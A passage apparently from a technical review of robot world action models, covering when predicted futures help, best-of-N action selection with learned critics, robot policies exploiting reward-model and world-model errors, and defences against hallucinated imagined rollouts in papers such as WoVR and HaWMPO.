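where a\* is the expert's action, a₀ the model's action without the future and a₁ its action with it. Suppose the expert moves 5 cm and the model without a future moves 4 cm. If the future changes this to 4.8 cm, u is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If it changes it to 6.5 cm, u is 1 − 2.25 = −1.25. The second change goes in the right direction but too far, which is the kind of error that matters when the target is as small as a stapler.

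Utility-WAM adds a small correcting network. In training, the team runs the model with no future, with a generated future and with the real recorded one. If the real future reduces the error by more than 5%, the correcting network learns to reproduce the change that future made to the action. Otherwise it learns to stay near the action the model produces without a future. This cut the loss on the stapler task from 54 points to 6 and on the can task from 34 to 14.

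Another small network learns to predict whether u will be positive before the model generates any video. It skips the video on 75.5% of RoboTwin decisions but only 13% of LIBERO decisions. Average success rose from 91.9% without video to 93.3% on RoboTwin, and from 97.4% to 98.9% on LIBERO. On a real two-armed robot, the full system succeeded in 53 of 60 trials, compared with 47 when the same model never generated video and 45 when it always did. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

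*Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined when a predicted future helps, using 500 trials on a real robot. A policy without access to the prediction failed relatively often while searching for an object or approaching it. With access, a larger share of the remaining failures came at contact. This fits the stapler result, but it doesn't show that the prediction harms contact, because fewer early failures automatically increase the share of later ones. When the researchers disturbed the prediction, search and approach suffered most from changes to its later part, while grasping and placing suffered most from changes to the next few moments.

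### How much rests on LIBERO

Together, these experiments show fairly clearly that a robot using a WAM can perform familiar tasks about as well without predicting the future as it acts, provided that it learned to predict during training. In unfamiliar conditions, it needs some representation of the future when it acts, but not a finished video. Zhou, Kapoor, Jang and their colleagues all support this second point with results on real robots, although each team was promoting its own replacement for full video generation.

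The details are less secure, because much of the evidence comes from LIBERO and its variants. Zhou and colleagues tested stopping the denoising early on only ten LIBERO tasks, and most of their other simulated tests use the same family. LIBERO also makes the dispute look smaller than it is, because results there alone would suggest that a plain pass over noise is always enough. Kapoor and colleagues found that the no-future design trailed full generation by three to seven points on LIBERO-PRO, but by 67 points on a real arm after training on Droid.

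Nobody has yet compared predicting no future, predicting it in one pass, and generating full video on a real robot in unfamiliar rooms, using one large model pretrained on data from many robots. Zhou and colleagues say that their conclusions may not carry over to such a model. Jang and colleagues tested 14-billion-parameter models but did not include a version that predicts no future, and FRED differs from DreamZero in more than the number of denoising steps. The comparison should also include precise contact tasks such as pressing a stapler, because the large drops in performance from imagining the future have so far appeared only in simulation. Ideally, a team with no method of its own to promote would run it.

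## Can learned scores pick the better action?

A robot that can predict the result of one action can also predict the results of several and choose among them. This best-of-N selection helps only if at least one of the N candidate actions is better than the one the robot would have taken anyway, and the score identifies it. With sixteen candidates, for example, selection can't affect whether the robot grasps a cup if all sixteen would miss it or all sixteen would succeed.

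### A perfect chooser and a real one

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured the two things separately for Cosmos Policy in the simulated kitchen RoboCasa. They saved the simulator's state at 48 decisions across four tasks and sampled 16 action chunks at each. They then executed every chunk from its saved state and let the policy continue until the task ended. Choosing a chunk at random succeeds in 68.9% of cases. This equals the average result of a single sample, because a random pick among independent samples has the same distribution as one sample, as *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out. Choosing perfectly, with knowledge of how every run ended, succeeds in 79.2%.

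The whole gap comes from six of the 48 decisions. At each of the other 42, the 16 candidates either all led to success or all led to failure. At those six, 17.7% of the candidates succeeded on average, so a perfect chooser gains 82.3 percentage points there, and 6/48 × 82.3 = 10.3 points overall.

Learned scores achieved none of this gain. On the same candidates, Cosmos Policy's value estimate and a vision-language judge each led to success at 66.7% of decisions. Neither picked a successful candidate at any of the six decisions where the choice mattered, though random picks would have found only about one. In a larger closed-loop test on 24 tasks, the robot chose among four candidates at every decision. It succeeded in 66.8% of trials with the learned value and 65.9% with a single sample, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the other 16 scoring rules did better. Two vision-language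 judges gave all four candidates the same score in 60.4% and 79.1% of decisions, and in those cases the robot executed the first one.

Yuan and colleagues propose that selection works only if the candidates lead to different outcomes, the predictions show the difference, and the score ranks the candidates correctly. If one chunk would close the gripper just short of the cup's handle, the predicted image must show the miss, and the judge must rate that chunk lower. In this study, the outcomes rarely differed. Picking more widely spaced candidates did not help, since a perfect chooser succeeded no more often with them. The team could not tell whether the remaining differences were missing from the predictions or not reflected in the scores, because it had no real images of the candidates' results to compare with the predicted ones.

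### How much of the gap is luck

The perfect chooser in that study has an unfair advantage because it already knows how each run turned out. Suppose four identical candidates each succeed 70% of the time, depending on what happens afterwards. The perfect chooser fails only if all four runs fail, so it succeeds 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99% of the time. It seems to gain 29 percentage points, although no candidate is better than any other.

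In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each candidate several times, chose the best using some of the runs and scored it on another. In the Oxford set-up they found a similar gap of 12.3 points, but choosing by three independent results per candidate kept only 9% of it. Three results are a noisy basis for choosing, so the 9% understates what a good judge could gain. With 17 runs per candidate on LIBERO-Plus, they estimated that between 24% and 52% of the apparent gap was real for Cosmos Policy, or at most about four points. The candidates were nearly identical, with gripper positions typically less than half a centimetre apart after 16 steps.

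The team made its own candidates by shifting the policy's action chunk by about 2, 5 or 10 cm along each axis. At the largest shift, the average shifted chunk did 7 to 14 points worse than the original, while the best one did 4.5 to 16 points better. Most of that gain remained when the runs were repeated. The best direction depended on the situation, so a robot needs a way to judge which candidate to use.

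Cosmos Policy's value estimate was poor at picking the better action. After further training on the policy's own runs, it distinguished promising situations from hopeless ones well, scoring an eventual success above an eventual failure in up to 90% of pairs. But within a single situation, its ranking of the shifted candidates had a correlation of only 0.01 with their results. This is probably because a cup in the gripper and a cup on the floor differ far more in value than two grasps at the same moment, so training mostly taught the network the large differences. A linear model using the internal features of the predicted future reached a correlation of 0.19, about the same as one using the real future (0.15), so the predictions contained useful information that the value estimate did not use.

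A correlation of 0.19 is weak, but it was enough to help. The selector first predicts whether the policy's own action chunk is likely to fail, and only then ranks twelve shifted alternatives. In preregistered tests, it raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 76.9% to 81.6%, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks absent from its training. Picking a random shift at the same moments lowered success. It is less clear that imagining outcomes was necessary, because on familiar tasks a ranker that saw only the current situation and the direction of the shift did nearly as well.

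### Why the highest score tends to be too high

A score is the true value of an action plus an error. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the highest error. On average, its score is too high by 1.03 standard deviations with 4 candidates and by 1.77 with 16.

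If the true values also vary, with standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, then

apparent gain = m · √(τ² + σ²)

true gain = m · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

where m is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. Suppose the candidates' chances of success vary by 5 points and the score's errors by 15. The best of 16 then appears to be 28 points better than average but is really 2.8 points better. With 4 candidates, the apparent gain is 16 points and the true gain 1.6.

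Under these assumptions, sampling more candidates always helps a little. But it can hurt if some kinds of bad action reliably get high scores, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this by adding errors to the judge, a physics simulator that predicted the next five steps of each candidate from the VLA π0.5 and scored progress and safety. They either added noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. In each of 60 simulated tasks, the robot chose among up to 75 candidates.

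| Judge | Safe completion | Runs with a safety violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (one candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors, 75 candidates | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Without errors, 75 candidates | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, even a faulty judge helped slightly. But with noisy positions, the success rate on the soda-can handover fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The team picked this example after seeing the results, and each percentage comes from ten runs. More worrying, when the team replayed saved decisions with a rule that accepts only candidates the judge rates as safe, the number of unsafe actions that passed rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A stricter filter can't remove these actions, because the judge rates them as safe.

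The team tried two remedies. One draws a candidate at random, with probability rising exponentially with its score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This raised safe completion by about four points for both errors in the arm's response and about one point for noisy positions. The other changes how much safety and progress count in the total score. It helped on some tasks, but when the simulated arm responded too weakly, it lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8%.

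### Where selection has helped

In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to judge which of two images shows more progress. They ran the policy repeatedly from the same starting scenes so they could pair a successful run with a failed one at the same moment. On eight RoboCasa tasks, the trained critic was right in 93.6% of comparisons. Gemini 3, without further training, was right in 54.7%, barely better than guessing.

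In use, the policy samples 100 action chunks and the system keeps five that differ widely. A video model predicts the image at the end of each, the critic compares all ten pairs, and the robot executes the chunk with the most wins. On a real arm, success rose from 23 to 32 of 50 trials at stacking a cup on a block, from 11 to 16 at picking up a Lego brick, and from 6 to 8 at putting the brick in a bowl. The total rose from 40 to 56 of 150 trials, a difference only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. With a critic trained without failures, the robot picked up the Lego brick in 12 of 50 trials, about the same as with no critic.

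In simulation, success across 18 tasks rose from 43.6% to 49.5%. The simulator itself rendered the result of each candidate action, so this is the gain with perfect predictions. On the real robot, the video model sometimes showed a successful grasp that then failed, and generating five videos took about 25 seconds on eight graphics cards.

*Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification* (Zhao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) chooses among candidates using a score that needs no training on robot outcomes. A world action model often predicts the scene from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. If the two predicted images don't fit a single three-dimensional scene, something in the prediction is probably wrong. The method estimates the depth of each point from both views and picks the candidate whose estimates disagree least. With eight candidates, it raised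 success by 1.1 to 2.1 points in all five combinations of benchmark and model. On RoboCasa, choosing among eight candidates with Cosmos Policy's value estimate did no better than taking a single sample.

The gains mostly stalled with 16 candidates. The team counted a selection as a false pick if the winner had an unusually good score although another candidate's predicted image was almost identical. False picks rose from 7% of selections with 2 candidates to 32% with 16, as one would expect if the highest score increasingly reflects error. Sampling extra candidates only when the motion in the first predicted video disagreed with the planned movement saved most of the computing time and kept about three quarters of the gain. The two disagreed at 26% of decisions on average.

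### Why the results differ

Whether learned scores help depends partly on how good the policy already is. With the geometric judge, one model's success rate fell from 96.7% to 92.1% on door and drawer tasks but rose from 73.3% to 83.7% on making coffee. The critic of Sudhakar and colleagues lowered success at moving objects from the sink to the counter from 88.8% to 75.7%, but raised success at closing a toaster oven from 35.6% to 62.3%. When a policy is nearly always right, most departures from its first choice are mistakes. The selector built by Gao and colleagues avoids many of these mistakes by intervening only when it predicts a failure.

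The critic's training data probably matters more. The scores that failed in the Oxford study had never been trained on the policy's own failures. Such training is not sufficient, though, because Cosmos Policy's value estimate still could not rank shifted candidates after being trained this way. The two critics with clear gains learned from different attempts that began in the same situation, and a robot has to compare such alternatives when it chooses an action. RoboRewardBench, a general benchmark, scores whole runs, so a judge that does well on it may still be unable to distinguish two action chunks that differ by a centimetre.

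How a system uses the critic may also matter. Guided Action Flow, which adjusts the action instead of reranking candidates, raised success on a real robot by 22.5 points. But its critic had also trained on the same policy's runs of the same tasks, which could help explain the large gain, and WEAVER improved performance on real tasks with plain best-of-N selection. A fair test would compare action adjustment with best-of-N selection using the same critic and policy.

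### Scores during mistakes and recoveries

A judge also has to detect when a run goes wrong and when it recovers. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 runs of a two-armed robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and marked the frames where the robot made a mistake, such as dropping a bottle. Their target value for progress falls during a mistake and rises again afterwards.

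The REMORA model keeps a memory of earlier images and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. Suppose the image fits two stages of the task equally well, one at 30% progress and one at 80%. The average, 55%, matches neither, so REMORA chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same probabilities. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and put the moments of a run in the right order slightly more often than REMORA.

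These figures are weaker evidence about mistakes than the benchmark's purpose suggests. They are averages over all frames, and only about 3% of the bottle frames show a mistake. Every run ends in success, so the benchmark can't test whether a judge recognises a run that has failed for good. The team also used a formula it chose to set the fall in progress during a mistake, rather than measuring how much work the robot lost.

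In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) question the use of a single progress score for the whole task. A large language model splits the task into steps, such as grasping the cup, lifting it and placing it, and writes a reward program for each. During practice, a vision-language model judges only whether the current step is complete. If it is, the robot gets a bonus and switches to the next step's reward.

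Policies that learned from scratch on 75 simulated tasks succeeded in 49.0% of trials with this method, compared with 4.4% to 11.8% for five models that score overall progress, including Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward. The comparison is uneven because the reward programs use exact positions and distances from the simulator, while the progress models use only images. Without those programs, when the robot received only a bonus for each completed step, success was 11.8%. The steps still seem to help, since in a separate test on fewer tasks, success was 67.8% when one step's reward was active at a time and 42.8% when all were active at once.

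The most useful result is that a step checker does more harm by accepting incomplete steps than by rejecting completed ones. In the experiment, a perfect checker was deliberately made to err. Success fell from 94.0% to 66.0% when it rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it accepted 30% of incomplete ones. After a wrong rejection the robot can try again, but after a wrong acceptance it moves on with the step unfinished, for example without the cup. Checking too often is also harmful, because each check is another chance to accept an incomplete step. If that chance is 5% per check, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of at least one wrong acceptance.

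Dividing a task into steps also lets the robot go back and repeat one. When the team undid part of a task during a trial, the robot recovered in 76.0% of cases if the checker could return it to an earlier step, and in 1.5% if it could not.

### Robots that exploit the score

A judge's errors can mislead a robot that chooses among a few candidate actions, but training on the judge's scores can uncover more of these errors over thousands of runs and teach the robot to exploit them repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a well-known case in which people watched a robot on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

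Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar problem with current reward models. They trained a policy to open the middle one of several drawers, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward, and counted how often the robot opened a different drawer. They then tested the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials in each row.

| Reward during training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
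| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's true signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, repaired | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

RoboReward had the same effect as Robometer. Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought that the training was going well.

The usual check of a reward model, whether it scores successes above failures, would not have caught the problem either. Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of pairs, but most failures are runs in which the robot achieves almost nothing, and these are easy to recognise. When the failure was a run with the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher in only 54% of pairs.

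The reweighting formula from the start explains why successes and wrong drawers both became more common. Training multiplies the probability of each kind of run by exp(score/β), then rescales, so wrong drawers can become more common by scoring above the average run, even if they score below successes. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong drawers 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. With β = 0.5 and every run given its group's average score, the formula raises successes to about 30% and wrong drawers to 23%, close to what the team measured.

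This gives a test that takes only a few hundred runs of the starting policy before training. One labels the results and checks whether wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they would replace. The test was right in all nine cases the team examined, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. In a task of stacking a red cube, the test flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training with Robometer raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it to zero in the other two.

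Several fixes failed. Gentler training slowed the increase in wrong-drawer runs but did not stop it. Subtracting the score for the instruction that names the other drawer did not help, because Robometer does not reliably distinguish which drawer an instruction refers to. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved also penalized successful runs, which often nudge other drawers.

In the repair that worked, shown in the table's last row, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position after each run. It then renders the images again, and Robometer scores the new ones. In these images, a robot that opened the wrong drawer appears to have done nothing. During practice on a real arm, someone would have to close that drawer by hand and film the scene again.

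## How accurate a world model must be, and about what

A robot that plans or practises inside a world model depends on the accuracy of both the model and the judge. Even a perfect judge will score a bad action highly if the world model wrongly predicts a good outcome. No learned model is right about everything, but some errors harm the robot's decisions much less than others.

### Good-looking video and useful prediction

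*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers test world models and arranges the tests on a ladder of eight levels.

| Level | Question | Typical test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Does the output look real? | image-quality scores, people's preferences |
| L1 | Does it match what happened next in a new recording? | differences between predicted and real images |
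| L2 | Does it show the task in the instruction? | a vision-language judge |
| L3 | Does it obey basic physics? | questions about contact and object permanence |
| L4 | Does changing the action change the result correctly? | altered actions from the same start |
| L5 | Does it predict success, reward or value? | error in predicted success |
| L6 | Does it rank policies as the real world does? | correlation with real success rates |
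| L7 | Do decisions improve when a robot uses it? | success after planning or training with the model |

A model can do poorly on the lower levels and well at the top. LeWorldModel predicts latents instead of images, yet robots can plan with it. The reverse also happens. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that measured both video quality and usefulness. WorldArena ranks models on 16 measures of video quality and on how well they evaluate policies, plan and generate training data, and the two rankings differ. In RoboWM-Bench, which converts generated videos into robot actions, video quality did not reliably predict whether the actions worked.

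The survey includes about forty papers that use world models to train, test or guide policies. Only about a dozen test L6. L1 and L7 are the most common levels, and many papers report nothing else. World-Gymnast, for example, reports only L7. A high final success rate shows that the whole system works, but it can't show that the world model's predictions were right, because success also depends on the reward model, the training method and the data.

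### Do predictions respond to the robot's actions?

A video generator that shows the same smooth grasp whatever the gripper does could score well up to L3 but would fail at L4. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this with an *Action Perturbation* (AP) score:

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Let Δ be the true change in the outcome when the robot alters one action slightly, and Δ̂ the change the model predicts. The model's score is its error relative to the true change, |Δ̂ − Δ| / |Δ|. Suppose a harder push moves the cup 2 cm further. A model that predicts 1.5 cm scores 0.25, one that predicts no change scores 1, and one that predicts 5 cm scores 1.5. A score above 1 is therefore worse than predicting no change. A constant error in the cup's predicted position doesn't affect the score, because it cancels when one predicted position is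 subtracted from the other.

The team took TD-MPC2 agents trained on two simulated tasks, inserting a peg and pushing a cube, and retrained only the network that predicts the next latent, using 100,000 steps from one of three sources. They then altered 34,400 actions per task and compared the predictions with the simulator. The table shows results five steps after the altered action.

| Training data | Peg: state error | Peg: AP | Push: state error | Push: AP |
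| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert runs | 0.154 | 1.39 | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| Expert runs with random noise in the actions | 0.120 | 0.75 | 0.033 | 0.62 |
| Even sweep of the workspace | 0.218 | 1.53 | 0.135 | 2.28 |

On the peg task, the model trained on expert runs was worse than one that ignored the altered action. A test of state error alone can miss this problem. One step after the change, the first two models had the same state error on the peg task (0.025), but their AP scores were 0.89 and 0.65. Noise did not always help, since it raised the one-step score on the push task from 0.76 to 1.31. Ten steps after the change, all three models scored above 1 on the peg task.

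The test requires two runs from exactly the same starting situation, so for now it works only in simulation. Gaggar and colleagues also leave open how closely the score relates to planning success.

Video models have a similar weakness. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) tests them on actions that experts did not demonstrate. Models trained on expert data often generated arm motions that did not match the commands, or broken scenes. The paper's remedy, WorldSync, trains on a wider range of actions and on the differences that result from altering an action. Policies that practised with it succeeded more often in simulation and on real robots. The weakness matters most when a policy practises inside the world model, because the policy can only improve on its demonstrators by doing something they did not do.

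### How errors build up

World-Gymnast's imagined attempts last up to 40 steps. If each predicted step keeps the scene right with probability 0.98, and no mistake is later corrected, a 40-step attempt stays right throughout with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. To reach 90%, each step would have to be right 99.7% of the time. A robot that plans with a world model can replace the prediction with a new camera image after every chunk of actions, but a policy that practises in imagination gets no new camera images during an attempt.

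The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds how far such errors can distort a policy's estimated return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. For every situation and action, the model's reward is off by at most ε_r, and it misjudges the probability of any next event by at most ε. Then

|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_r/(1−γ) + γεR/(1−γ)²

V is the policy's true value, V̂ is its value inside the model, and γ is the discount. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears squared because the model can mispredict at each of about 1/(1−γ) steps, and each wrong prediction can change the value by up to the whole remaining return, R/(1−γ). An error in the reward affects only its own step, so the reward term grows linearly with the horizon.

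With R = 1, ε = 0.02 and a perfect reward, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 198, although the return can't exceed 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) traces this looseness to the way the standard proof handles compounding probabilities. A tighter calculation tracks them directly. After t steps, the model is still right with probability at least 0.98ᵗ, so it is wrong with probability at most 1 − 0.98ᵗ. The possible discounted losses then add up to at most about 1.5 for γ = 0.9 and 66 for γ = 0.99, so even this calculation guarantees little for long tasks.

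The lemma assumes that the model's error is small everywhere, including in situations its training data never covered, and that the model receives the complete state of the world. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses the average error on the recorded data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected them. The effect of model error still grows with the square of the horizon, which is why some methods keep imagined rollouts below ten steps.

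### Errors that don't affect the decision

The lemma assumes the worst about each mistake, but many mistakes cost nothing. A model that predicts the wrong pattern on the tablecloth is wrong at every step, and the robot can still shelve the cup. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, makes this precise with the *Bellman update*, the calculation that estimates a situation's value from the next reward and the value of what follows:

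T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The action a comes from the policy π, v is a value function and s′ is the next situation. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

Suppose closing the gripper secures the cup 80% of the time, a state with value 0.9, and lets it slip 20% of the time, a state with value 0.4. The expected value is 0.80. A model that always predicts a slightly loose grip with value 0.80, on a cup of the wrong colour, gives the same value update if it also predicts the same reward. The model gets the colour wrong and omits the uncertainty in the outcome, but it still ranks this grasp correctly against the alternatives.

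Grimm argues that a model with limited capacity should use it for predictions that help planning. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go with an internal model that was never trained to reproduce the board. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), classical methods ignore how an agent will use the model, and so may learn irrelevant details. TD-MPC2 applies a similar idea to robots by keeping information in its latents that helps predict reward and value.

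The equivalence may fail when the task changes. If the robot has to pour from the cup, a secure grip might still be worth 0.9, but a loose one only 0.2 and a slipped cup 0. The true average is then 0.72, while the model's is 0.2. Requiring the model to work for more policies and value functions leaves fewer acceptable models. Dependence on the task weakens the main attraction of a world model, which is that one model should serve any task. For this reason, Yu and colleagues want researchers to state the tasks, policies, time span and intended use before they report a model's accuracy.

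### Policies that exploit a world model

Training a policy inside a world model can make a rare model error common. Suppose the model is accurate except that, when the gripper closes just above the cup and misses it, the model predicts that the cup rises. The policy makes this faulty grasp in 2% of attempts and succeeds in 60% of the others. Its imagined success rate is 60.8%, close to the real 58.8%. Training in the model rewards the faulty grasp every time, so the policy learns to use it more. If it does so in 90% of attempts, its imagined success rate is 96%, but its real success rate is 6%.

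A robot can thus learn to exploit a world model's errors, just as it can a reward model's. Yu and colleagues define the *exploitability gap* as the return a trained policy gets inside the model minus the return it gets in the real world. In the example, the gap grows from 2 points to 90, although the model has not changed. An L6 test with a fixed set of policies would probably miss this, because none of those policies learned to exploit the model's errors. Almost none of the forty or so papers report the gap. Yu and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, researchers run the model's highest-scoring action sequences on a real robot and see whether they succeed.

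### WoVR's three defences

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assume that a learned simulator will always hallucinate to some extent, and try to limit the harm with three defences. They improve their policy, a version of OpenVLA, by comparing groups of imagined attempts, much as World-Gymnast does.

- **A more controllable simulator.** The world model, based on the five-billion-parameter version of Wan, receives the robot's actions through two separate routes in the network. It always receives the first image of the attempt along with recent ones, which keeps the background and objects from drifting. In training, the team adds slight noise to the recent images so that the model learns to cope with its own imperfect output.
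- **Shorter effective rollouts.** Some imagined attempts start from real images recorded shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. In the earlier example, a rollout from the beginning reaches step 40 with a correct scene 45% of the time. A rollout that starts at step 32 does so 85% of the time.
- **Realignment with the policy.** The team trains the world model on 1,500 runs of the starting policy, lets the policy practise, and then records 1,000 runs of the improved policy to update the model. Practice continues in the updated version.

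The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, starting from a policy trained on either one demonstration per task or all of them.

| Method | One demonstration | All demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Practice in the true simulator, 2,500 runs | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier learned-simulator method | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

Each method used the same 2,500 runs in the true simulator for each group of tasks. WoVR gained more because its world model used those runs to generate many more imagined ones. Jiang and colleagues also removed defences on two of the four groups.

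| Version | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 50.0% |
| No realignment, 1,500 runs of the starting policy | 75.8% |
| No realignment, 2,500 runs of the starting policy | 77.5% |
| No starts from key frames | 79.7% |
| All three defences | 82.5% |

With the same amount of data, realignment added 5 points and key-frame starts added about 3. Most of the gain came from practising in the model at all, although no version left out both realignment and key-frame starts. The training curves show why realignment helps. Before it, success in the model could keep rising while success in the true simulator lagged, and afterwards the two were closer. The team tested the parts of the more controllable simulator only on video quality, so their separate effects on the policy are unknown.

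On a real Franka arm, WoVR raised average success on three tasks from 51.1% to 80.0%, while WMPO reached 64.5%. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, WoVR raised success from 15.5% to 28.9%, while WMPO reached 18.9%. Each average covers 90 trials, so the gap between the two methods on the Piper could be due to chance.

In October, the same group's *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks and to policies that use three cameras. In one task, a two-armed robot packed a phone in about 70 seconds over four stages, from positioning the box to closing the lid. The world model increasingly overestimated success at later stages when it generated the whole task from the start. Its estimates were much closer to the real results when it started from real images at the beginning of each stage.

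| Practice in imagination | Phones packed in 20 trials |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 |
| From the start of the task | 10 |
| From the start, with a reward for each stage | 11 |
| From a single key frame, a simplified form of WoVR's method | 10 |
| From each stage, as often as the robot usually reaches it | 4 |
| From each stage equally often | 15 |

The last two versions both used short rollouts from real states, so short rollouts alone don't explain the best result. With the uneven starts, the robot finished the last stage in only four of the 18 trials that reached it, presumably because it had practised that stage too little.

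Zhou and colleagues also measured how much improvement is lost by practising in an imperfect learned model instead of the true simulator. In two simulated tasks, WoVR+ raised success from 70.7% to 91.8% and from 72.7% to 93.8%. Practising in the true simulator until the policy stopped improving gave 94.5% and 98.8%. The learned model therefore provided 80 to 90% of the gain from the true simulator. Both tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, are short, so the share may be smaller for long ones.

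### Penalising hallucinated segments

Unlike WoVR, *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each imagined segment is plausible, using a network that gives every eight-frame segment a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. To produce training data for this network, the world model predicts segments of real recordings, and the predictions are compared with the recorded images. The target score combines agreement in visual features, depth and motion with a general measure of image quality. Once trained, the network needs only the predicted images, the actions and two reference images.

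During practice, the system reduces the reward R for a segment according to its score:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still earns a reward of 0.7. Like World-Gymnast, HaWMPO computes advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of eight attempts' rewards. If the hallucinated success is the only one, the division cancels the penalty, and its advantage is 2.47 with or without the penalty. If there is also a genuine success, the penalty lowers the hallucinated one's advantage from 1.62 to 1.21 and raises the genuine one's to 1.96. The penalty therefore favors genuine successes over hallucinated ones, but has no effect on advantages when all the successes are equally hallucinated.

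The next table shows success on three groups of LIBERO tasks after 200 updates.

| Tasks | Starting policy | Practice without the penalty | Practice with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 61.5% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 64.0% | 61.6% |

The penalty clearly helped on the Spatial tasks, but the version without it was ahead after 120 updates on the Object tasks and throughout on the Goal tasks. A stronger penalty (α = 1) raised success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, but the team found this strength by trying several on the same benchmark. On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, WoVR succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 without realignment and 27 for the starting policy. These differences could easily be due to chance.

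The evidence for the hallucination detector itself is more convincing. People judged 18 of 50 segments to be hallucinated. The detector scored the hallucinated segment higher than the sound one in 94% of pairs. A score based on image quality alone ranked only 31% of pairs correctly, so the hallucinated segment usually looked better than the sound one.

### Contact, hidden state and uncertainty

Contact is hard to model partly because cameras don't show force. A gentle grip and a firm one can look the same until the cup slips, and an opaque cup can look the same full or empty. Wang and colleagues note that friction and material properties are hard to identify from images alone. WoVR, WoVR+ and HaWMPO don't use touch or force readings, so their world models must infer forces and physical properties from how objects have moved so far.

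WoVR+ also assumes that the arm always reaches its commanded position. Zhou and colleagues tested this assumption on recorded movements, and on unfamiliar tasks it was more accurate than the learned alternatives. But if a lid jams and the arm stops short, the predicted joint positions will still show the arm at its commanded position.

Hidden objects cause a related problem. WoVR+ receives the first image of the attempt and four recent ones, which reach back only 1.2 seconds in the phone task. Once the lid has covered the phone for longer than that, the images may not show whether the phone is in the box. WEAVER's longer memory makes this problem less likely but still possible.

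Progress is slower on soft materials than on rigid objects. With WoVR, the Piper arm folded a towel in six of 30 trials, up from three. With π0.5 as the starting policy, success at folding a towel rose by only 10 percentage points, compared with 27 for picking up a cube and 30 for picking up a tomato. Granular materials have received less testing, though WEAVER's tasks included pouring coffee beans.

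All these errors would be less dangerous if a world model also estimated how likely its predictions were to be wrong, because a planner or training method could then avoid the unreliable ones. The estimates would have to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. One common approach is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. However, models trained only on successful grasps may all predict that a bad grasp will succeed, and training several large video models takes a lot of compute.

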